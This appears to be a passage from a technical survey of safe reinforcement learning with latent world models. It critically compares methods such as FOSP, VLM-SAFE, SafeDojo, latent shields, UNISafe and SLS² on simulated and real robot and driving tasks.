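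When the robot starts to act, FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a new one alongside it. At every step, both policies propose an action. The agent scores each proposal by its normalised future reward minus its normalised future cost, then picks one at random, giving the higher score a higher probability. Early on, the robot can rely on the offline policy while the new one improves.

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds. The recordings for each task contained 200 episodes from each of three policies, one safe, one unsafe and one random. The most useful control is SafeDreamer with the same offline training and 500,000 steps of fine-tuning. These are the averages over the five tasks.

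| | FOSP | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after offline training | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| Cost after offline training | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Reward after fine-tuning | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Cost after fine-tuning | 0.54 | 1.01 |

FOSP's advantage over SafeDreamer is mostly in reward. The two agents were about equally safe when the robot started to act, and on PointPush1 both had a cost of about 18. After fine-tuning, the difference in cost came entirely from PointButton1, where FOSP's cost was 2.1 and SafeDreamer's was 4.5. On the other four tasks, FOSP averaged 0.15 and SafeDreamer 0.13.

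SafeDreamer's online planner, which trained for 500,000 steps without recordings, reached an average reward of 13.0 and a cost of 1.77. Offline training therefore seems to help, but the comparison doesn't count the collisions in the recordings, which would also have had to happen if the data had been collected on a real robot.

Cao and colleagues ran FOSP on a real robot arm, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles. After offline training, they gave the arm three tasks with obstacles or targets that were not in the recordings. It violated the constraint in 50% to 60% of tests before fine-tuning and in 20% to 30% after 40 gradient steps. The arm adapted quickly but was not yet safe, since it still violated the constraint in four to six of the 20 tests for each task.

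### VLM-SAFE: a language model scores the scene

An indicator cost records that a collision happened, but a human driver also slows down for cues that come before any collision, such as a stopped school bus. Qu and colleagues use a vision-language model, Qwen-VL-8B, to supply such cues so that a driving agent can learn from them.

The agent learns entirely from drives that Qu and colleagues recorded in the CARLA driving simulator using trained DreamerV3 agents. For each recorded moment, the language model receives the front camera image and the car's speed and returns a safety score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the prompt's examples, an empty highway scores 1.0, a red light scores 0.3, and an imminent crash scores 0.1 or less.

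The driving agent receives a 128×128-pixel bird's-eye image with the planned route and the intentions of other vehicles drawn in. Its world model, a DreamerV3 with extra heads, learns to predict the language model's score from these images, so the language model is not needed when the car drives.

The score plays a smaller part than the idea suggests. The Lagrangian constraint uses a separate cost from the simulator, which combines collision risk, time to collision, distance to other vehicles and departure from the lane. The language model's score only changes how strongly the policy imitates a recorded action:

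$$\tilde w=\big(\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\,\alpha(s)\big)\,e^{\beta A^r(s,a)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a minimum strength. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a state with a score of 1 keeps its full weight and a state with a score of 0.2 keeps 28%. The factor is the same for every action in a state. If the car is approaching the school bus, braking and accelerating both lose 72% of their weight, and their ratio stays the same, as Qu and colleagues prove. The score makes the agent learn less about reward in risky scenes, and the simulator's cost has to teach it to brake.

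Qu and colleagues tested the agent on six kinds of driving task. The table shows how the cost changed as they added first the constraint and then the language model's score to DreamerV3. It also shows how often the full agent reached its destination.

| Task | Cost, DreamerV3 | With constraint | With constraint and score | Arrival rate, full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane road | 22.15 | 21.59 | 18.75 | 20% |
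| Lane merge | 2.53 | 2.64 | 2.48 | 26% |
| Left turn | 1.74 | 3.81 | 1.76 | 52% |
| Navigation | 51.62 | 46.39 | 42.12 | 1% |
| Right turn | 2.71 | 3.67 | 2.78 | 19% |
| Roundabout | 5.77 | 4.09 | 3.65 | 8% |

Adding the score lowered the cost on every task, which is the best evidence for using it. But on the lane merge and the two kinds of turn, the full agent's cost was about the same as that of DreamerV3, which has no constraint.

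The cost limit was 10. If it applies to the total cost of an episode, every version, including the one without a constraint, exceeded it on the four-lane road and in navigation and stayed within it on the other tasks. The experiments therefore show little about whether the agent can enforce a limit.

The full agent also had the highest driving score on five of the six tasks, ahead of behavioural cloning (plain imitation), conservative Q-learning (a standard offline method), DreamerV3 and FOSP. But conservative Q-learning reached its destination in 59% of episodes on the four-lane road, three times as often as VLM-SAFE.

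The experiments lack a control that replaces the language model's score with a number computed from the simulator's cost. This control would also learn less about reward in risky states, so without it the results don't show whether the language model's understanding of the scene matters.

### SafeDojo: practising inside a video generator

SafeDojo applies the same general idea to a much larger policy, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements of a robot arm. SafeDojo starts from OpenVLA-OFT, already trained on collision-free demonstrations. Its world model is Wan 2.2, a video generator adapted to predict the next frames from the arm's planned movements.

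For each starting scene, the policy produces 16 imagined attempts in blocks of eight steps. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task has succeeded. Another, the safety head, uses the world model's current latent state and the next eight planned actions to predict the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. It learned from 1,500 simulated episodes for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions.

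The researchers reduce each attempt $i$ to a reward $r_i$, the average success estimate, and a cost $c_i$, the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. There is no critic. The policy learns from how each attempt compares with the other 15:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{std}(c)}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ enforces a limit of 0.2 on the group's mean cost, rather than a budget on total cost. An attempt with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit. The researchers acknowledge that meeting the limit in imagination does not show that the real constraint holds.

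SafeDojo reports results on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an obstacle stands near the object the arm has to move. All the agents in the table below started from the same policy. SafeVLA uses a cost constraint but no world model, WMPO uses a world model but no cost, and AEGIS filters the actions of the finished policy. The last column averages the results for 16 tasks.

| Agent | Task completed | Completed without contact | All episodes without contact |
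|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |

SafeDojo touched obstacles less often than WMPO, so its cost signal probably helps. It was hardly safer than SafeVLA, and its lead over SafeVLA comes from completing more tasks. With the obstacles in new positions, SafeDojo and SafeVLA essentially tied, completing 49.6% and 49.5% of tasks without contact.

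The results on real robot arms were stronger. Over five tasks with ten trials each, SafeDojo completed 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without contact. SafeVLA completed 20, 18 of them without contact. WoVR, another agent with a world model but no cost, completed 33 but touched the obstacle in 22 of those. The researchers used no recordings of unsafe behaviour on the real robots, so what SafeDojo learned about collisions in simulation seems to have carried over.

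The ablations cover a single simulated task. Removing the safety head lowered the rate of safe completion from 48% to 38%. The starting value of $\eta$ mattered more, with rates of 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, which leaves little time for the multiplier to adjust from a bad starting value. The main results use 0.2 and include this task, so some of SafeDojo's lead may come from tuning.

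### When the label itself is wrong

The simulator computes the correct cost in most Safety Gym experiments, but a learned or language-model label has no such guarantee.

Qu and colleagues checked the language model's scores against the simulator's cost. On average, the score fell as the cost rose, as it should. But the score could stay high even when the cost exceeded 0.9, which usually means that a crash was imminent or had already happened. They attribute this to the language model being poor at recognising accidents in simulated images, and to some of the crashes being rear-end collisions that the front camera could not show.

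To fix this, they cap the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost is above 0.9, so the simulator corrects the language model in the most dangerous scenes. Recordings from a real road would need another source of correction, such as a crash sensor, which would not register a near miss.

SafeDojo reports a ROC-AUC between 91% and 97% for its safety head on held-out imagined episodes. This is the probability that a randomly chosen step with contact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen step without. ROC-AUC measures only ranking, so halving every predicted probability would not change it, but would lower a predicted cost of 0.3 to 0.15, below the limit of 0.2. At the selected checkpoint, the mean predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, while the finished agent touched an obstacle in 27% of the simulated test episodes.

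Unbalanced recordings can also lead to wrong predictions, even when the labels are correct. Cao and colleagues varied the share of safe and unsafe episodes in FOSP's offline data. Training on mostly safe data produced an aggressive policy that often broke the constraint, while training on mostly unsafe data produced one that was too cautious to explore. They attribute both results to the world model's poor cost predictions. This complicates data collection for robots, because safe episodes are the easiest to record without damage.

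An ensemble could help with FOSP's problem, because its members may disagree about situations that are rare in the recordings. It would help much less with a systematic error in the labels, because every member would learn the same error, for example that a rear-end collision looks safe.

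## Checking actions in latent space: shields, safety filters and conformal planning

A cost budget permits some accidents, which may be acceptable when the cost counts brief entries into a hazard zone, but less so when it counts toppled shelves. Shields and safety filters use a latent world model to check each action just before the robot carries it out, and replace any action that the model predicts will lead to failure. The proposed actions can come from any policy, including a person operating the robot by remote control. SafeDreamer's online search also checks plans before the robot acts, but it compares their predicted cost with a share of the budget.

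### Shields and safe sets

In classical shielding, an engineer writes a model of the environment and a formal safety rule, and a program blocks actions that could break the rule. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which replaces the handwritten model with Dreamer's learned one, the RSSM. An added head labels each latent state as safe or unsafe.

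Before the agent takes an action, the shield simulates several short futures that start with that action and then follow the agent's policy. The futures are two steps long in a grid world with images and six steps long in a simple driving task. If the share of futures with an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until one passes, and picks an action at random if none does. With 20 futures and a threshold of 0.15, for example, it rejects an action if at least four futures are unsafe. A shield with such a short horizon can miss a crash that is already unavoidable but lies beyond the simulated steps.

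A shield built on an untrained model may also block nearly every action, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the model. He et al. therefore leave the shield off at first and phase it in. They also penalise the agent whenever the shield intervenes, so that it learns to trigger the shield less often.

In a grid with a fixed layout, the shield reduced violations after training from 2.25 to 0.30 per episode, and violations during training from 2,306 to 1,262. When the layout changed every episode, violations after training fell from 33.7 to 4.5 per episode, but violations during training fell by only 8%. The model has to be trained on violations before it can predict them. A shield with access to the real simulator had no violations in either grid.

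*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) combined latent rollouts with safety critics, which can estimate danger beyond the end of a rollout. Its agent no longer needed the shield to be introduced gradually.

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduces Latent Space Safe Sets, a method that trains a classifier to recognise latent states from which the agent can complete its task. The agent may explore only where it can reliably return to this safe set. Wilcox and colleagues tested the method in four settings, including a simulated pushing task and a physical robot that routed a cable.

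### Latent safety filters

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train a filter to recognise states from which a robot can no longer avoid failure. For example, a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets too sharply by its closed end will spill them, even if it stops before the first one falls out. A classifier that recognises spilled sweets in an image detects this failure too late to prevent it. Control engineers compute the states that lead inevitably to failure with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which normally requires known equations of motion. Nakamura and colleagues use a world model's predictions instead.

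The filter has three learned parts. The failure classifier $\ell(z)$ is positive if latent state $z$ looks safe and negative if it shows a failure. The value function $V(z)$ estimates the lowest classifier score that the robot will meet from $z$ onwards if it acts as safely as it can. The fallback policy picks the action with the highest value. The value function satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\,\mathbb E\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

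where $z'$ is the world model's prediction of the next latent state after action $a$. A cost critic adds up future costs, whereas $V$ keeps only the worst moment, so nothing that happens later can make up for a failure.

Here is an invented example with three latent states.

| Latent state | Classifier score | Possible next states | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: the robot holds the bag still | 1.0 | Steady or sliding | 1.0 |
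| Sliding: the sweets are moving but still inside | 0.6 | Spilled | −1.0 |
| Spilled | −1.0 | Spilled | −1.0 |

The calculation works backwards from the spilled state. The sweets stay spilled, so that state has a value of −1. In the sliding state, every action leads to a spill, so the value is min(0.6, −1) = −1, even though the classifier rates the state as safe. In the steady state, the robot can keep holding the bag still, so the value is 1, the lowest score it has to encounter.

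Suppose a human operator tries to yank the bag upwards. The world model predicts the sliding state, whose value is −1, so the filter replaces the yank with the fallback action, which holds the bag still. If the operator lifts gently and the model predicts the steady state, the filter lets the action through. In practice, Nakamura and colleagues allow an action only if its predicted value exceeds 0.4 in simulation or 0.3 on the real robot, which leaves room for errors.

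The recursion alone does not determine the value of the steady state, because any number from −1 to 1 would satisfy it. The filter therefore uses a discounted version:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\,\mathbb E\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Only a value of 1 satisfies this for the steady state. But discounting can also make the filter miss distant failures. If a spill is inevitable in $k$ steps and the classifier score is 0.6 until then, the value is $0.6-1.6\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is positive whenever the spill is ten or more steps away, so the filter would classify the state as safe even though a spill is inevitable. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the value is still negative when the spill is 9,000 steps away.

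Another weakness is that the value function averages over random outcomes. An action that leads to a value of 1 half the time and −0.8 the other half averages 0.1, which counts as safe if the threshold is zero. Nakamura and colleagues mention more cautious options, such as using a measure of the worst outcomes like CVaR or taking the lowest value among several samples.

### Blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They tried 250 starting positions. The fallback policy, which used images, kept the car safe in 240 of them, compared with 246 for a policy trained with the car's true state.

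A simulated arm then had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a rule against contact would not have worked. Each row covers 50 attempts.

| Filter on the arm's policy | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Critic that predicts the risk of violation, threshold 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
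| The same critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter avoided the risk critic's trade-off, but its safety advantage was small. It toppled blocks in 10 attempts, while the two versions of the critic did so in 14 and 11, and chance could explain these differences.

On a real robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues used a different world model, which predicts the features that a pretrained vision network extracts from images. They trained it on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the sweets spilled. They produced a risky policy by training it on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, which didn't spill when lifted by the wrong end. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which corresponds to a fall from 11 to 4 out of 15. In three of those four, less than 5% of the sweets fell out, while the unfiltered policy often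 spilled about 85%. The filter didn't interfere with a policy that already handled the bag well.

### When the model imagines a safe outcome

All of these results depend on recordings that cover the relevant failures. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model without such recordings, using images of a car that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When they used the model to predict the car driving into the rectangle, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe position elsewhere.

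The model produces this impossible jump because it has learned to output latent states that resemble its recordings. No recording shows the car inside the rectangle, so the model outputs a familiar state instead, and the failure classifier rates that state as safe. The value function makes the problem worse because it takes the maximum over actions. If the model wrongly predicts an escape for even one action, the value function rates the failure as avoidable.

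A test for unfamiliar situations therefore has to consider both the state the robot starts from and the action it takes, because the predicted latent state may look ordinary. In an experiment with the car, a filter that tested only latent states for familiarity recognised 56% of the unsafe states, while one that tested states and actions together recognised 87%.

UNISafe, a method by Seo and colleagues, trains an ensemble of small networks on top of a world model that has already been trained. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state. The ensemble has five networks for the robot arm and ten for the car. Ensembling the RSSM itself is harder because its latent states keep changing while it trains. Seo and colleagues tried the kind of RSSM ensemble that ActSafe uses and found that it learned weaker representations and gave less reliable uncertainty estimates.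 But UNISafe's networks all share one encoder, so if the encoder leaves a hazard out of the latent state, the whole ensemble will miss it.

### Disagreement relative to noise

UNISafe measures disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged distribution minus the average entropy of its members. (Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.) If all members predict the same distribution, the result is zero, however wide that distribution may be. For two members with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with means a distance $\Delta$ apart, in one dimension, the formula reduces to

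$$u=-\ln\Big[\tfrac12\big(1+e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\big)\Big].$$

If the two means are 0.2 apart, then $u\approx0.38$ when $\sigma=0.1$ and $u\approx0.005$ when $\sigma=1$. The variance of the means, which is the epistemic term in the standard identity, is 0.01 in both cases. But networks that learn from very noisy transitions will disagree a little by chance, and the divergence gives such disagreement less weight. A doorway that a moving obstacle blocks at random should therefore get a low score. However, a single Gaussian describes "blocked or clear" poorly, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may fail when there are several distinct outcomes.

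### From disagreement to a threshold

The filter treats a transition as unfamiliar if its score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. UNISafe sets $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, which ranks the scores of held-out examples and picks a cutoff that a new example from the same source will stay under with a chosen probability.

Steps within a recording depend on each other, so UNISafe gives each held-out recording a single score. For example, the score could be the disagreement level that at most 10% of the recording's steps exceed. With 99 held-out recordings and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new recording from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of having 90% or more of its steps at or below the threshold.

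This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions. If the ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction, the score stays low and the transition passes.

UNISafe then treats unfamiliarity as a kind of failure. It replaces the classifier score with

$$\tilde\ell=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor, and applies the same recursion as before. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and $\kappa=1$, a state with a classifier score of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.9 gets min(0.8, −0.6) = −0.6. The recursion also carries this backwards, so the filter intervenes before the robot reaches a point from which every action leads somewhere unfamiliar. CERL and ActSafe use disagreement or the highest predicted cost to stay within a budget under a log barrier, whereas UNISafe rules out any transition over the threshold.

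### What the uncertainty estimate added

One test with the car used 1,000 safe recordings that never entered the forbidden areas. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states. The test suits the method because the recordings stop exactly where the danger begins. If the recordings had also left out a harmless area, the filter would have treated that area as unsafe too.

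Stronger evidence comes from a task in which a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block on the bottom one. The filters learned from 3,000 recordings, and each was tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
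| UNISafe with the divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with the largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, but it replaced five times as many actions. The filter in the last row, which is based on predicted noise (an aleatoric quantity), replaced about the same share of actions as UNISafe but failed more often, 25% compared with 20%. UNISafe's improvement therefore seems to depend on where it intervenes as well as how often. LAMBDA's ablation could not separate these two explanations.

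Using the variance of the means led to slightly fewer failures than using the divergence, but the arm then ran out of time in more than a quarter of attempts. A version that learned only from successful recordings, and so treated every failure as unfamiliar, failed in 28% of attempts. Labelled examples of failure are therefore still useful even when the filter has an uncertainty estimate.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulls a block from a Jenga tower and places it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the plain latent filter. A human operator could still tilt the blocks and work them loose, because UNISafe did not override familiar movements.

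### Constraints that arrive as images

These filters learn one definition of failure before deployment, but a household robot might have to keep clutter off one part of a table today and a different part tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify what to avoid by supplying an image of it.

AnySafe uses a small network to map latent states into a space where similar failures lie close together. The filter scores the current state by its cosine similarity, in that space, to the user's image of what to avoid. During training in the world model, AnySafe picks random recorded images and treats each one as the failure to avoid, so the value function and fallback policy learn to take the image as an input.

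The user also has to specify how similar to a failure a state must be to count as one. They label pairs of images that show the same kind of failure, and conformal prediction uses these labels to set a similarity threshold. With nine such pairs and a target of 90%, the threshold is the similarity of the least similar pair. If that is 0.62, any state with a similarity of 0.62 or more counts as a failure. A new pair that the user would call similar then has at least a 90% chance of meeting the threshold.

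This guarantee limits missed failures but not false alarms, the reverse of UNISafe's. It covers only the similarity score, but the filter applies the same threshold to the value function, on the assumption that the value function's errors are small. Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a simulated car and on a real robot arm that swept objects across a table. For any single constraint, it performed about as well as a filter trained only for that constraint.

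### Planning with room for prediction errors

A filter corrects a policy one action at a time. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead presents SLS², a planner whose plans include a margin for the world model's errors. The model predicts the next latent state without reconstructing images. In the constrained tasks, it encodes each image as only 5 or 12 numbers, and the latent state also includes the change in these numbers since the previous image.

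The planner needs a bound on its prediction errors. For a recorded transition, let $e$ be the difference between the actual and the predicted next latent state. The transition's score is $r=e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes which directions tend to have large errors. For a plan of $T$ steps with a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the planner sets the bound $q$ to the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta/T)\rceil$-th smallest score among $n$ held-out transitions. With $n=999$, $T=10$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is the 990th smallest score. The score of a new transition then exceeds $q$ with probability at most 1% at each step, so the probability that this happens at any step of the plan is at most 10%.

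At each decision, the planner does the following.

1. Search for a sequence of actions that leads towards the goal, together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from it.
2. Add up the effects of all errors within the bound, which gives a tube of latent states around the plan.
3. Require the whole tube to lie on the safe side of a failure classifier and inside the region that the calibration data cover.
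4. Execute the first action, then plan again from the next image.

The feedback rule keeps the tube narrow. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.1 in one dimension. After ten steps without feedback, the robot could be 1.0 away from its plan. If feedback halves the deviation at every step, the robot stays within 0.2 of its plan, so it can safely pass much closer to an obstacle.

Nath and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks, with 35 starting positions and goals for each. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation.

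| Task and constraint | SLS² | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm, forbidden joint angles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving a rope past an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The second column gives the most informative comparison, because the two planners differ only in whether they allow for prediction errors. For the cube and the rope, however, $\Sigma$ is a fixed matrix, so the error bound is the same size everywhere. The improvement on these tasks therefore comes from a calibrated margin, not from an estimate of where the model's predictions are unreliable.

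The comparison with the latent safety filter is less reliable. Nath and colleagues built the filter themselves on their own world model, and it did worse than no filter on the rope task, so it was probably working badly. They did not test UNISafe.

SLS² takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per decision, while the cube and rope recordings have 20 steps per second. A simulator can be paused during planning, but a moving arm often can't be. Nath and colleagues ran only the unconstrained version on real arms.

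### The guarantee and its assumptions

Nath and colleagues prove under three assumptions that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every latent state and action stays within the tube throughout a plan.

- The errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Roughly, they must look like further draws from the same source.
- The error sets used in planning are large enough to contain the sets at the states the robot actually reaches. A fixed $\Sigma$ ensures this.
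- The feedback controller works for every error within the bound. The planner checks this with a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, and the proof adds no allowance for the error of that approximation.

The theorem concerns latent states, so whether the rope really clears the obstacle also depends on the failure classifier. A separate conformal threshold ensures that the classifier catches a chosen share of new violating images from the same source as the calibration images. But a planner searching for short routes may favour latent states near the classifier's boundary, where mistakes are most likely.

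Nath and colleagues also permit a high failure probability for the rope, setting the calibration level to 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the other two tasks. The theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube over ten steps if 0.4 applies to the whole plan, and guarantees nothing over that horizon if it applies to each step. The rope task had no violations in 35 episodes, which is much better than the proof requires but still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%.

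A shift in the data breaks the first assumption. Suppose errors exceed the bound in 1% of steps in the calibration data, but the robot's new surroundings raise this to 20%. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such error in ten steps is 89%, well above the theorem's limit of 10%. The planner itself can cause a shift, because it chooses actions to reach its goal while the calibration data come from other controllers. A heavier rope or different lighting could also cause one.

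Requiring the robot to stay inside the calibration region offers some protection, but this check uses only latent states. Seo and colleagues found such checks weak in their own world model, because predictions about unfamiliar situations can look familiar. UNISafe is also limited because it assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. New calibration data from the changed conditions would restore the conformal bounds, but the robot would have to collect that data while the old bounds no longer hold.

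## How the agents compare on the same tasks

The papers on LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer report results for tasks such as PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. LAMBDA and Safe SLAC were tested in nearly the same way, so their numbers can be compared with some care. The SafeDreamer experiments used a different budget, cameras and action repeat, so their results can be compared only with the reruns of LAMBDA and Safe SLAC in the same paper.

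### What the normalised scores leave out

To average over tasks, As and colleagues follow Ray and colleagues and divide each result by that of an unconstrained PPO agent:

$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\mathrm{PPO}}},\qquad \bar J_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\;J_c^{\mathrm{PPO}}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\mathrm{PPO}}} .$$

The three scores cover return, episode cost and cost rate. If PPO has an episode cost of 60 and the budget is 25, an agent with a cost of 32 scores 7/35 = 0.2, while agents with costs of 9.1 and 24.9 both score 0. The score can be used to check whether an agent keeps within the budget, but it can't be used to tell which of two safe agents is safer. LAMBDA scores 0 on all six tasks, although its costs range from 9.1 to 23.1.

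The cost score also depends on the budget. An agent with a cost of 20 scores 0 with a budget of 25, but 18/58 = 0.31 with a budget of 2. Normalised costs from papers with different budgets are therefore not comparable.

The return score depends on how good the reference agent is. LAMBDA's return of 16.7 on CarGoal1 gives it a score of 1.28, which implies a PPO return of about 13. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports a return of 34.8 for TD-MPC2, a newer unconstrained agent, on the same task in Safety-Gymnasium. With TD-MPC2 as the reference, LAMBDA would score 0.48. TD-MPC2 had sensor readings and trained for five times as many steps, so it isn't a fair target for LAMBDA, but its return shows that an agent can score above 1 without being close to the best possible return.

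The cost rate does not account for the length of the run. On PointGoal1, LAMBDA has a higher normalised cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian, a constrained agent without a world model (0.483 compared with 0.405), but it trained for 1 million steps and TRPO-Lagrangian for 10 million. Converting the rates back to totals gives a training cost of about 34,000 for LAMBDA and about 285,000 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The total matters more for a robot that learns in a real building.

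### Safe SLAC and LAMBDA

Safe SLAC and LAMBDA both learned from 64×64 images with an action repeat of 2, a cost discount of 0.995 and a cost budget of 25. Hogewind and colleagues compared Safe SLAC with LAMBDA's published scores instead of rerunning LAMBDA. They used three seeds to LAMBDA's five and averaged the last five evaluations of each run.

Safe SLAC earned a higher return than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2, it was slightly behind LAMBDA after 1 million steps and needed about 40% more steps to catch up. It kept improving until its run ended at 2 million steps. Hogewind and colleagues point out that LAMBDA's return had levelled off before 1 million steps, but LAMBDA's run ended at that point, so its return at 2 million is unknown.

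The Safe SLAC summary also includes Safe SLAC+, which uses the retuned multiplier rate on DoggoGoal1 and the full 2 million steps on PointGoal2. Plain Safe SLAC is the version to compare with LAMBDA because it uses one set of hyperparameters and the same number of steps as LAMBDA on PointGoal2.

Safe SLAC needs less computation per step than LAMBDA because it neither samples world models nor generates imagined rollouts. A million steps on PointGoal1 took Safe SLAC 10 hours and 14 minutes, 23% less than the 13 hours and 20 minutes LAMBDA took on the same hardware. However, Safe SLAC needs more steps to match LAMBDA on PointGoal2. If each step takes as long there as on PointGoal1, Safe SLAC would need about 14 hours and 20 minutes, an hour more than LAMBDA.

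On a physical robot, 40% more steps would add only about 12 minutes, based on the estimate by As and colleagues that a million steps with the Point robot correspond to roughly 30 minutes of movement. The additional collisions would probably be a bigger concern than the delay.

### Did pessimism waste LAMBDA's budget?

Hogewind and colleagues argue that LAMBDA's pessimism leaves part of the cost budget unused, and that a less pessimistic agent could use the rest to earn more reward. The published costs allow a rough test of this argument. The last column of the table compares LAMBDA with its unconstrained version.

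| Task | LAMBDA's cost | Share of budget used | Return without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 36% | Somewhat higher |
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 45% | Similar |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46% | Higher |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 86% | Similar (both failed) |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 87% | Similar |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 92% | Similar |

LAMBDA used most of its cost budget on three of the six tasks, including CarGoal1, where Safe SLAC still earned a higher return. LAMBDA was only 1.9 units of cost under budget on that task, so the unused budget probably doesn't explain the difference in return.

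On PointGoal1, LAMBDA left more than half of its budget unused, as the argument predicts, but removing the constraint did not noticeably raise its return. Leaving the budget unused therefore seems to have reduced its return little, if at all.

The argument fits PointGoal2 and DoggoGoal1 better, since LAMBDA stayed under its cost budget there and its unconstrained version got more reward. But some of that extra reward may have required a cost well above the budget of 25. A better test would be to train LAMBDA with the average cost estimate instead of the highest one and change nothing else.

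### SafeDreamer's rerun of both agents

Huang and colleagues ran LAMBDA and Safe SLAC from the original code on five image-based tasks, with five runs of 2 million steps each. SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Safe SLAC's cost fell but levelled off above SafeDreamer's.

The 94.3% reduction may overstate the difference in actual collisions. Huang and colleagues report normalised costs, which have the budget subtracted, and they may have calculated the reduction from these. For example, a fall in cost from 22 to 3 is a reduction of 86%, but with a budget of 2 the excess falls from 20 to 1, a reduction of 95%.

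The rerun also differed from the original tests in several ways.

| Setting | Original tests | Rerun | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 25 | 2 | LAMBDA and Safe SLAC face a limit they were not tuned for |
| Action repeat | 2 | 4 | Fifteen imagined decisions cover 60 simulator steps instead of 30, but the robot can correct its course only half as often |
| Cameras | Front | Front and rear | All agents can see hazards behind them, so returns may differ from the original papers |
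| World model | First Dreamer for LAMBDA, SLAC for Safe SLAC | The same, compared with DreamerV3 | SafeDreamer may predict better whatever its safety method |

Huang and colleagues chose the higher action repeat because they found it helped both LAMBDA and SafeDreamer, and they used the same cameras for every agent. These two changes make the rerun hard to compare with the original papers, but they don't obviously favour SafeDreamer over the other agents in the rerun.

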